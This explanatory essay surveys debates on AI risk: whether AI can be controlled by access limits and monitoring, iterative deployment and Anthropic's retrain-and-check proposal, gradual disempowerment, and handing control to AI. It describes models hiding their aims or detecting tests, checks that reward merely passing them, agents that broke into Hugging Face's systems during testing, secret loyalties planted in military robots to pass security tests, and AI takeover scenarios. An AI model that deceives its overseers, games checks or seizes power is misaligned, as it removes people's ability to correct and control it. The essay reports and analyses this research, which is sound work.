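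Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Yudkowsky most deeply about whether people can stop a very capable AI from gaining dangerous power. Both sides expect AI to keep becoming more capable. Yudkowsky thinks a very capable AI would find a way to take that power, so everything depends on its goals. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can prevent this with methods that engineers already apply to other systems: giving an AI access only to what its task requires, monitoring it, making its actions reversible, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, including that such control is enough without alignment and that advanced AI will spread slowly.

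Narayanan and Kapoor also make the disputed claim that catastrophic misalignment is a speculative risk, meaning one that further research might show to be zero. Another risk in this category was the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. They settled the question by observing the asteroid for longer, but observing an AI while it has little power may not show what it would do with a great deal of power.

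### Resilience and the events of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can predict AI's effects well, so they want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, rather than rely on one forecast. Better defences for hospitals and power grids are useful whether the attacker is a criminal, a criminal with AI or an AI acting alone. The main alternative is nonproliferation, which means limiting who has powerful AI. They object that a single failure would defeat the whole policy, and that it concentrates power in the companies that have the AI.

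The case for resilience still depends somewhat on which forecast is right, however. They would promote resilience partly by making powerful AI widely available, and they acknowledge that this could release an uncontrollable superintelligence, if one is possible. Anyone who thinks that outcome is likely would see their policy as a bet too.

By 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor had to defend the view against people who accepted only part of it. The journalist Derek Thompson agreed that AI was affecting jobs slowly, since economic growth was average and American unemployment was below 5 per cent. But he thought its dangers in hacking and biology could justify extraordinary government measures, such as banning the sale of some models. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) conceded that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Slow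 diffusion therefore offers little protection against misuse, so their argument about misuse depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers.

Narayanan and Kapoor think defenders can benefit more from AI than attackers do. For years, software tools have been far better than humans at finding certain security flaws, and anyone could download them. Defenders gained more from these tools because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting AI would delay attackers by only a few months, since freely downloadable models are at most that far behind the best ones. Nuclear nonproliferation worked as well as it did because bombs need enriched uranium, and AI has no equivalent. They also say that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. Their security software example shows that defenders can gain the advantage, but that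 took years, and a delay of a few months may matter a lot to a hospital that hasn't yet fixed its computers.

Narayanan and Kapoor's other work that year concerned the gap between what AI can do and what it does dependably. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a paper they wrote with Stephan Rabanser, which proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind. In August, according to *At a glance*, a list of their essays, they argued from two case studies that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research. Two cases are not many, and the finding may not hold for long because the field moves so fast.

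Their view also doesn't cover the whole century. They describe a world with much more advanced AI than today's, but say they don't know what comes after it. They think trying to say more would be like trying to predict computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Even if they are right about the next few decades, the most dangerous AI might still arrive in the 2070s.

### Release, failure and repair

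AI companies make a more practical version of the argument, known as iterative deployment. Tests before release miss faults that seem obvious afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Sydney, Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which went badly wrong in long conversations because its developers evidently hadn't expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. Releasing a model exposes such faults while they are still fairly harmless, so the company can fix them before releasing a stronger one. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, the safeguards need to improve only slightly too.

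This reasoning covers faults that appear after release, but a model can do damage before then. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. A developer that wants to learn from small failures has to contain its models during testing as well as after release.

Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* applies the approach to a model's training as well as its release. It proposes that developers concentrate on catching and fixing misalignment rather than rely on a theory to predict whether training will produce an aligned model. They would examine each model in several largely independent ways. If they found a warning sign, they would look for its cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. They would keep monitoring the model after release and repeat the process if new signs appeared.

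Anthropic accepts that this means doing without strong, principled arguments that a model is safe. It expects developers to understand early AGI about as well as they understand machine learning today, much less well than aerospace engineers understand aircraft. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the same contrast when they compare AI with the Apollo programme, but conclude that developers shouldn't go ahead. Anthropic replies that waiting for a full understanding could take many years, and that it can't count on having that long because of competition and weak regulation.

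The proposal applies only to AI about as capable as human experts. Anthropic expects two of the proposal's assumptions to start failing once AI reasons much better than people. Repeated retraining might never produce a model that passes, and a model that did pass might not be aligned. Anthropic hopes that by then, earlier systems will be able to do much of the research needed to align later ones.

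### The argument over optimism

Several researchers became much more hopeful around the beginning of 2026. Transformer reported that in January David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. His new figure assumes no further progress on alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left his job in AI safety the month before because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work.

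One reason for the change is how developers now build AI. In 2019, leading researchers still debated whether a machine that learned by trial and error in simulated worlds could ever grasp human values. Language models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and Garriga-Alonso thinks this helps them understand those values fairly well. He also thinks people can fail at alignment many times and still recover, because no new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. New models need a great deal of capital, they improve fairly slowly during training, and progress has been very smooth.

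Models' understanding of human values and their inability to seize power are separate grounds for hope, and the second matters more for a correctable series. If a model understood human values but could seize power, a single mistake about its goals might be fatal. Developers can misjudge several models and correct them if none can seize power. But Yudkowsky's reply to Barak applies here too, since smooth progress can still lead to a model able to take over.

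In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads the team that stress-tests alignment at Anthropic, agrees that most current language models are pretty well aligned. He remains very worried because he thinks developers have so far met only the easy version of the problem. Developers can fix a fault and check the result when a person can read what the model did and judge whether it was acceptable, but they lose that ability when the model does things too complex for anyone to judge.

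In early 2024 he estimated how likely each of three ways that training might produce a dangerous model was to become a catastrophic problem. He gave 5–10 per cent to learning from human writing alone, and has since lowered that to 1–5 per cent. He gave 10–15 per cent to later training that accidentally favours a misaligned character. He gave the highest probability, 20–25 per cent, to training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, because gathering resources and influence helps with almost any such task. In late 2025 he thought developers had done too little of that training for the danger to appear. The good behaviour of models up to then is therefore only slight evidence about the case that worries him most.

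Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that methods for using AI to supervise stronger AI had worked better than he expected. But he also expects many things to break once models are far beyond human ability. Amodei puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. Dalrymple's figure is lower, but the same article points out that it is still a one in 20 chance of human extinction. Both figures are personal judgements, and they measure different outcomes, since a future can go very badly without human extinction.

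### What correction requires

Four conditions underlie this disagreement. For a series of deployments to be correctable, people must be able to see failures, survive them, learn lessons that also apply to the next system, and act on those lessons in time. All four are necessary. For example, a town that saw every flood coming and understood why its dam leaked would still flood if nobody repaired the dam.

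The obvious threat to visibility is an AI that hides its aims. Hubinger points out that the misaligned models found so far were easy to catch, since they wrote down their bad intentions and were fooled by invented scenarios. But models are getting better at detecting when they are being tested. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it had seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that would clearly have escaped thorough testing. This is limited evidence, because any case that nobody caught would be missing from the record.

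A better reply is that people can look inside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem in which the defender has this advantage, and expect better AI to improve detection as well as deception. Hubinger argues that a more capable model may get better at behaving well during a test, but won't clearly get better at avoiding the thought that it is pretending. Researchers who could read its thoughts would still see failures that its behaviour concealed. How well this works will depend on tools that are still immature.

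Some failures stay hidden for more ordinary reasons. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes incidents from May and June 2026 that came to light only after the Hugging Face attack, and warns that European reporting duties have gaps. Better laws could help with that, but harm whose cause is uncertain is harder to deal with. After a car crash, investigators can usually tell whether the car was at fault, but researchers still disagree about how much harm social media algorithms have done.

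Whether people survive an AI failure depends on how much power the AI had when it failed. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations give a system important work only after it has proved itself on less important work, so a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would never get to run a factory. The usual objection, as with Yudkowsky and Soares's Bob, is that a system might behave well only until it had enough power to misbehave. Narayanan and Kapoor propose keeping any one system from getting that much power, however well it behaves.

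They recognise some exceptions, such as one company's AI agent controlling nearly every consumer device, where a single fault could destroy data on a catastrophic scale. They also leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and different pressures. This is a large omission, because armies have strong reasons to hand decisions to faster machines if their enemies do, and a failure there could be much harder to survive than one in a bank or a hospital. The argument that failures are survivable is therefore much stronger for civilian AI than for AI in general.

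A failure is informative if the lesson still holds for a more capable system. Anthropic points out that repeated repair could mislead developers, because retraining a model until it passes every check may produce one that is merely good at passing checks. Suppose the checks miss one misaligned model in a hundred and never reject an aligned one. If half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, a model that passes has about a 1 per cent chance of being misaligned. If 99 in every hundred attempts do, the chance is about 50 per cent. Developers would need about two attempts on average to get a pass in the first case and about 50 in the second, so a pass that follows many failures is less trustworthy.

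Using more checks helps only if they fail for different reasons. Six checks that each miss a third of misaligned models would together miss about one in 730 if their errors were independent, but one in three if the same models passed all six. Anthropic thinks developers with a full set of excellent checks could plausibly repeat the cycle thousands of times without weakening them much, whereas with two or three checks even a handful of rounds could go wrong. To find out which situation they are in, researchers can deliberately build misaligned models and see whether colleagues catch them. A model that goes undetected shows that the checks are inadequate, but catching every model is weaker evidence that they are adequate, because researchers can't build every kind of misaligned model.

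Hubinger wants researchers to use such models to study dangers that haven't yet arisen by accident, including those from the long real-world tasks he worries about. This is a good answer to the complaint that people can learn only from today's easy failures, but researchers must still guess correctly what the harder failures will look like.

Finally, people have to act before the next failure does more harm than they can repair, and sometimes they do. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part, regulators introduced curbs such as circuit breakers. The self-driving car company Cruise lost its licence and fell behind its more careful rival Waymo. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as evidence that markets and regulators together can reward safety. But they describe regulators as slow to act on social media, and many decades passed before people expected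 carmakers to be responsible for safety.

The slow institutional change that makes AI spread gradually can also delay repairs. Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. An institution that takes decades to adopt a useful tool may take just as long to adopt a defence, while attackers and AI developers don't have to wait for it. In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that the American government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides of the debate support, such as transparency and auditing. They blame too many veto points and procedures, and want to repair normal policymaking rather than bypass it. That may well be the better long-term policy, but it makes AI safety depend on political reform with no deadline.

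Some people who believe alignment is possible think this is the hardest condition to meet. According to Transformer, the AI researcher Stuart Russell has said that companies would have to make AI millions of times safer to match the level of risk people accept from nuclear reactors, and that they won't do so without regulation. Greenblatt thinks the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7 per cent, but only with the political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety.

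## Gradual change that cannot be undone

Several writers think AI could spread gradually, without any single failure too large to survive, and still leave humanity in a condition from which it can't recover. No AI would have to seize power, and people might lose it over time rather than on a particular day. These writers therefore reject the assumption, made in the case for a correctable series, that people will be safe if they repair each failure in time.

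### How small harms could add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until a further event causes an irreversible collapse. These disruptions include disinformation, surveillance and job losses, which researchers usually class as ethical or social problems and study apart from existential risk. Kasirzadeh thinks this separation is dangerous because nobody keeps track of how the problems combine.

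A single superintelligence could reach nearly every part of society at once, and nothing would slow it down. An ordinary AI system affects only a few parts, such as finance or the news, but its effects can spread to others. Kasirzadeh compares this to a power grid, where the failure of one station can overload others until they fail too. Each disruption reduces society's ability to recover, so the next one does more harm.

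A simple model shows how accumulative risk differs from a run of separate accidents. Suppose a society can at first absorb a shock of size 100. Each year, new harms from AI lower that limit by 5 and repairs raise it by 3. After 20 years the limit is 60, and the society would survive a shock of size 50. After 30 years the limit is 40, and the same shock would destroy it. If repairs raised the limit by 5 a year, it would stay at 100. Accumulative risk therefore requires repairs to fall persistently behind new harms, which may not happen even when there are many harms.

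Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER" after the initials of the harms. AI assistants help run homes and cities. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals hijack online household devices, including mirrors and refrigerators, to launch ever larger attacks on power grids and communications. Small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. Democracies watch their citizens almost as closely as dictatorships do, and people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and one centred on China.

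Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts stop essential services and bring down already unstable financial markets. People protest and riot, and years of disinformation have left them too distrustful to cooperate in restoring order. Previously minor faults in AI systems get worse under the strain and spread through hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may collapse for good.

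The story explains well how the harms make one another worse. But a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would be a disaster in a healthy world too, so it's hard to tell how much the earlier damage contributed. The story also doesn't explain why the survivors could never rebuild. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 went from a regional health crisis to a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread everywhere, but economies and supply chains recovered, so it isn't evidence that the damage would be permanent.

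### When institutions no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a stronger reason why a gradual loss might be permanent, one that doesn't require a collapse. They start by asking why the economy, culture and the state serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer these systems deliberately when they vote, go on strike or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that the systems can't run without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

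In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their work. Earlier machines preserved this dependence because they took over only narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, but AI that could do nearly all mental work would end it. Even firms with doubts would feel pressure to adopt AI, since a firm that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to one that didn't. Expectations could speed up the change, because if people think AI will soon do a certain job, fewer will train for it, and employers will have more reason to use AI.

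States similarly need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need pushed governments to provide schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces, and those people can refuse orders or support a coup. Governments that rely on oil revenue tend to be less dependent on their citizens and less responsive to them, and a government that relied on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, so good institutions can survive a change in the state's source of revenue. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and there is no example yet of a democracy lasting when its citizens do none of these things.

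Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful it could become. That limit would weaken if AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves. Microsoft's Sydney chatbot is an early and fairly harmless example. Users posted their conversations with it online, and these entered the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in another company's model.

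Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between absolute and relative disempowerment. In the absolute kind, people struggle to meet even basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. In the relative kind, people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is in some ways flourishing with modern tools although their cultures are marginal within modern states. They count relative disempowerment as an enormous loss too, even if living standards never fall, because humanity could no longer choose how its resources are used. Someone who cares mainly about living standards might disagree.

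### How the three systems weaken one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that let these systems keep one another in check can also spread harm. Governments regulate markets, for example, and public opinion restrains governments, but the tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence both government policy and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI could do the same, and favourable laws would make them even richer.

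Even a successful remedy can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose most people lose their jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. Nobody goes hungry, but citizens depend on the state for money while the state no longer depends on them for taxes. If it later turns against them, they will have little to bargain with. The state might also try to protect people from harmful AI-made culture, but it would then have more control over what they see and hear. Giving voters more power over the state would help limit that control, but it would also make politics more vulnerable to any influence AI had on voters' beliefs.

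This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the overall process. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) finds no single agent or defining event behind a gradual loss of control. Since there is no one model to fix, much of the work has to come after models are built, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their needs.

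Stephen Casper, an incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, says in an interview with Liron Shapira, *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE* (2026), that he would like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He worries less about a rogue AI than about a handful of companies with extremely powerful AI and a public too weak to restrain them. If he is right, better alignment could make gradual disempowerment worse, because companies could hand more work to systems they trusted.

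### Christiano's earlier version

Christiano described a failure of this kind in *What failure looks like* (2019). He offered a two-part story as an alternative to the usual picture, in which a powerful and malicious AI surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage. He thought that picture was probably wrong. In one part of his story, a slow catastrophe happens because machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure. Reported crime, for instance, is easier to count than actual crime, so an AI that police use to lower the figures might do it by discouraging people from reporting.

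In the other part of Christiano's account, training, like competition in economies and ecosystems, produces patterns of behaviour that tend to expand their own influence. Such patterns could come to dominate a system and then cause a sudden breakdown. Christiano called the slow ending a whimper and the sudden one a bang. The bang resembles Kasirzadeh's scenario because a long decline precedes a rapid collapse. In Carlsmith's case of long-term correlation, by contrast, humanity loses control bit by bit. The account by Kulveit and colleagues is closer to the whimper, since it doesn't assume that AI systems seek power.

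Christiano now thinks the danger may be much closer. In lectures that 80,000 Hours republished as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he warned that an out-of-control swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. This is compatible with his earlier story, because a takeover would be easier in a society that already relied heavily on AI. But if a takeover comes that soon, the slower changes that Kulveit and colleagues describe won't have had time to finish.

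### Should people hand over control on purpose?

By late 2026 people in the AI industry were arguing about whether to give up control deliberately. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended the idea in *Against Against Handover* (2026). He uses "handoverism" for the view that people should put their own interests first, but that well-aligned AI in positions of control might serve those interests. He rejects successionism, the view that AI should take over at humanity's expense. He sees the state as a provider of services such as public order, and thinks people should automate those services if AI provides them better.

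Alexander's best argument, like *Gradual Disempowerment*, starts from the observation that workers and soldiers can stop a would-be tyrant today and that AI will probably replace both. He concludes that keeping people in charge of AI would be dangerous too, because anyone who commanded an AI army could stage a coup. Even if the president, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve every order together, they could divide power among themselves. He suggests making the AI soldiers loyal to democracy itself. He grants that this is a form of handover, and compares it to the trust people already place in human soldiers, "just more final".

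This is the mildest of five proposals. Another would let a perfectly aligned AI run for president, and a third would give each citizen an AI representative that votes as the citizen would with more time and knowledge. The most extreme would put a godlike AI in charge. If people were satisfied that it was fully aligned, Alexander writes, "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity." Some of these proposals would be much easier to reverse than others. Citizens could overrule their AI representatives on any vote, but they could take power back from a godlike AI only if the AI allowed it.

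In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) quotes that passage and objects that most of humanity has never consented to such an arrangement. "It is difficult to see what democracy would mean in such a world", she writes. She also doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent enough. An employee of a large AI company told her that rule by AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other option once superintelligence arrived. By contrast, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a post, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," and called for technology that gives everyone more agency, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026).

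Amodei also rejects handover, writing that "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea". He argues that defenders of autocracy have always promised better or faster decisions, and that people shouldn't give up self-government for efficiency even when the promise is true. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer that Amodei supports handover, based on his writing and on more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover, and says the general public strongly opposes it.

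Each side has good reason to fear a permanent mistake. Alexander points out that the defenders of freedom have to win every time, because a would-be dictator needs to succeed only once. But if people gave power to an AI whose values they had misjudged, they might never be able to correct the mistake. The choice between these risks depends heavily on whether anyone can verify an AI's values before it has power, a difficulty Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate with Bob.

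People could also hand over control without deciding to. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, an online draft shared for feedback, distinguishes between trusting an AI and letting it make decisions. Someone might trust an AI to be honest and obedient but still not want it in charge. A commenter replied that a president who makes every decision personally, but relies on an AI's briefings, has come close to a decision handoff "in disguise". Much of what Kulveit and colleagues describe would look like this. Politicians would still vote on laws, but AI would advise them on which laws to pass and then write those laws.

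### Would people notice and turn back?

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences doubts that society would slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the risks worse, and leave out conflict, organised resistance and changes in what people think AI means for them. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares a new technology to an open door that people can decide not to walk through. Jedlička therefore expects AI's progress to stall, branch or reverse in ways these scenarios don't allow for.

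Jedlička also points out that beliefs about the future can change it. A sound bank may fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before such AI exists, which he calls a social singularity. This is a good reason to doubt that the change would be smooth, and an upheaval could leave people worse off.

The criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance at length. They argue that people might well notice what was happening and still fail to stop it. A firm or country that refused to go through Roland's door would fall behind those that did. Resistance can also make the problem worse. Kasirzadeh describes a cycle in which citizens resist surveillance, the government responds with more of it, and democratic institutions grow weaker.

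After Wang's post, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. Such demands count against the idea that the public will passively accept gradual change, although they are a long way from becoming law. People also still have most of their leverage, because a general strike is a much more serious threat to an economy that runs on human work. The trend may therefore be easiest to reverse early, when people have the least evidence that they need to.

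People may also lose the skills they would need to reverse the change. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that people need practice to stay competent enough to oversee AI, and that AI now does the work that used to provide it. A hospital might decide after twenty years that doctors should make all diagnoses again, and find that few of them still could. It could train new ones, but that would take years, and patients would need care in the meantime. The loss of skills therefore makes reversal slow and expensive rather than impossible.

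Kulveit and colleagues show how these obstacles could reinforce one another, but not whether they would be strong enough to stop a determined public. That depends on how soon people act and how quickly their leverage declines, and nobody has good estimates of either.

### Is there a hidden decisive moment?

It would help to know in advance where the point of no return is. Kasirzadeh says that setting thresholds would take historical evidence, expert judgement and constant monitoring, but she leaves their values to later work. She also leaves open which early signs would show that society was close to one. She responds to critics who find the accumulative hypothesis too complex to be useful by saying that its complexity is realistic and helps people see what to monitor. That may be so, but without thresholds they won't know which readings are dangerous.

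Familiar measures might be misleading. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a simple model, inspired by the work of the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Someone who watched only wages would think things were going well until shortly before the collapse. Workers' share of income might give an earlier warning, but it wouldn't show how far that share could fall before people lost the power to raise it again.

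If there is a point of no return, the gradual view may seem to have a decisive moment after all. By Ord's definition, any true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history", so an accumulative catastrophe would have such a moment too, but people would fail to recognise it.

However, the point of no return may not have a definite date. In the earlier model of a society whose resilience falls by 2 a year, a shock of size 80 becomes fatal after 10 years, one of size 50 after 25, and one of size 20 after 40. So the date depends on which shock comes, and people could delay it by working harder on repairs. The ability to recover might also decline gradually. If the chance of reversing the trend fell steadily from 90 per cent to 10 per cent over forty years, it would drop by two percentage points a year, and no single year would settle the outcome.

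Even a sharp threshold wouldn't amount to a decisive window, because the outcome would depend on decades of earlier choices. The year in which society crossed it might be much like the year before, with no decision that could have prevented the crossing. This century would still be pivotal if the last realistic chance to turn back came before 2100. But if nobody could recognise that chance, the people alive at the time would have little influence in MacAskill's sense. A deliberate handover, such as a law that put AI in charge of the army, is the exception, because it would happen on a specific date and people could debate it beforehand.

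## Many irreversible decisions within a few years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and his Forethought colleague Fin Moorhouse expect a great many decisions as consequential as deliberately handing power to AI, in the space of a few years. They think people could align AI and still settle the future badly. AI would speed up technology in general, and new technology forces choices about weapons, government, property and law. They are arguing against a view they find common among people who expect superintelligence, that everything depends on alignment. Those who hold it think humanity loses control for good if alignment fails, and that the aligned AI solves any remaining problems if it succeeds.

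### A century of progress in a decade

Their calculation starts from the growth rates of human and AI research effort. Human effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. AI effort, which they measure by the number of human researchers needed to do the same work, grows much faster. In early 2025 they estimated that the computing power available for running AI was growing 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling tenfold a year. Together these give 25-fold growth a year, about 600 times the human rate. AI's growth hardly affects total research effort while AI does little of the research. Once AI does as much as people do, which they think likely within two decades, the total starts to grow at close to AI's rate.

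More research doesn't bring proportionally more technology, however. Researchers find the easy ideas first, and when many work at once they duplicate one another's efforts. MacAskill and Moorhouse capture both effects with a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S<sup>0.75</sup> × A<sup>−2.4</sup>

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The first exponent means that a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times as fast. The second means that each doubling of the technology level cuts the growth rate to about a fifth, unless research effort rises to compensate. If effort grows by 4 per cent a year, technology improves by 1.25 per cent a year (0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4), which they treat as the ordinary pace.

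For progress to go ten times as fast, research effort must first jump about 21.5-fold. It must then grow by 40 per cent a year, because ideas get harder to find ten times as quickly. Ten years of that growth multiplies effort by another 29, so a century of progress in a decade takes about 620 times today's effort.

The conservative version of the calculation leaves out the feedback loop in which AI improves AI, and assumes that companies can no longer enlarge their training runs. Efficiency still improves 2.5-fold a year and the computing power for running models doubles each year, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. By the equation, that would bring more than 300 years of ordinary progress. They give roughly even odds that the feedback loop would accelerate progress, in which case effort would grow about 25-fold a year. On their figures, a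 century of progress within a decade requires AI that can replace human researchers, but not an intelligence explosion in the strict sense.

Research also takes laboratories, equipment and experiments that nobody can hurry, such as drug trials. To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse treat thinking as 70 per cent of the input to research, which is roughly labour's share of research spending, and assume that the physical input doesn't grow. That raises the required increase in thinking to about 7,000-fold. They use 10,000-fold, and a ten-million-fold increase is still a thousand times larger.

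But this formula lets extra thinking make up for missing experiments without limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse credit the economist Phil Trammell with an alternative in which researchers first do the tasks they can share out, and eventually have little left to do except wait for results. A ten million-fold rise in effort then brings growth to 19.6 per cent a year, about 13 times the model's normal rate of 1.5 per cent, but only at the end of the decade. If effort rises steadily, growth averages about seven times the normal rate, which gives 70 years of progress in ten, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that the case for a full century of progress is no longer clear on these assumptions. Still, even forty years of new technology in ten would put governments under great strain, so their worry about hurried decisions doesn't depend on the exact figure.

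### Thirteen days in thirty-one hours

To show what such a pace would mean, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis takes 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. The Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made in 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

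People would still think, talk and sleep at their usual speed, so the effect would not be the same as if everything sped up equally and the same events happened sooner. It would be as if the same inventions had arrived over the whole century, but everyone had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Many institutions also keep fixed timetables. In 2020 the American drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator must give 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

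The same fact weakens the comparison a little. The pace of a standoff between two governments depends largely on the people involved, so faster invention wouldn't necessarily shorten a crisis from 13 days to 31 hours. It would leave less time between crises to fix the problems they expose. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline about eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. If technology advanced ten times as fast and diplomacy didn't speed up, nearly seven years' worth of new weapons could appear in that time.

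### What the decisions would fix

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls a development a "grand challenge" if how it is handled significantly affects the value of present and future life. Examples include AI takeover, engineered diseases, extremely persuasive AI, and insect-sized drones (a large aircraft hangar could hold one for every person on Earth). Some grand challenges are opportunities, such as using AI to improve public debate. Their outcomes don't all become permanent in the same way, as the cases of political power, space and digital minds show.

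A decision about who commands powerful AI could lock in who holds political power. Most obviously, a ruler could replace soldiers with loyal machines. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a less visible route in a paper listed in Forethought's catalogue, *Our research*. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into military robots, which would pass the army's security tests and carry out a coup once deployed. A single person might manage this, even in an established democracy. Better AI wouldn't help the losers, because the winners would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before AI takeover, since an AI could seize power more easily with help from people who already have some.

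Power could also shift between countries without a coup, because faster growth makes a head start more valuable to a country, just as it does for rival AI projects. The country behind could still recover if growth slowed, and its nuclear weapons might protect it in the meantime. That protection would disappear if the leading country built a missile defence so good that it could attack without fear of retaliation.

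Decisions about space could settle who owns nearly everything humanity might ever use. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so whoever first built industry off the planet could outgrow everyone else without fighting them. In a historical parallel, Russia expanded its territory fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours, and it is still powerful largely because of that land. Other star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, in which case the first settlers could keep them indefinitely. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that sending a one-kilogram probe to each of ten billion galaxies at 99 per cent of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun emits in a minute.

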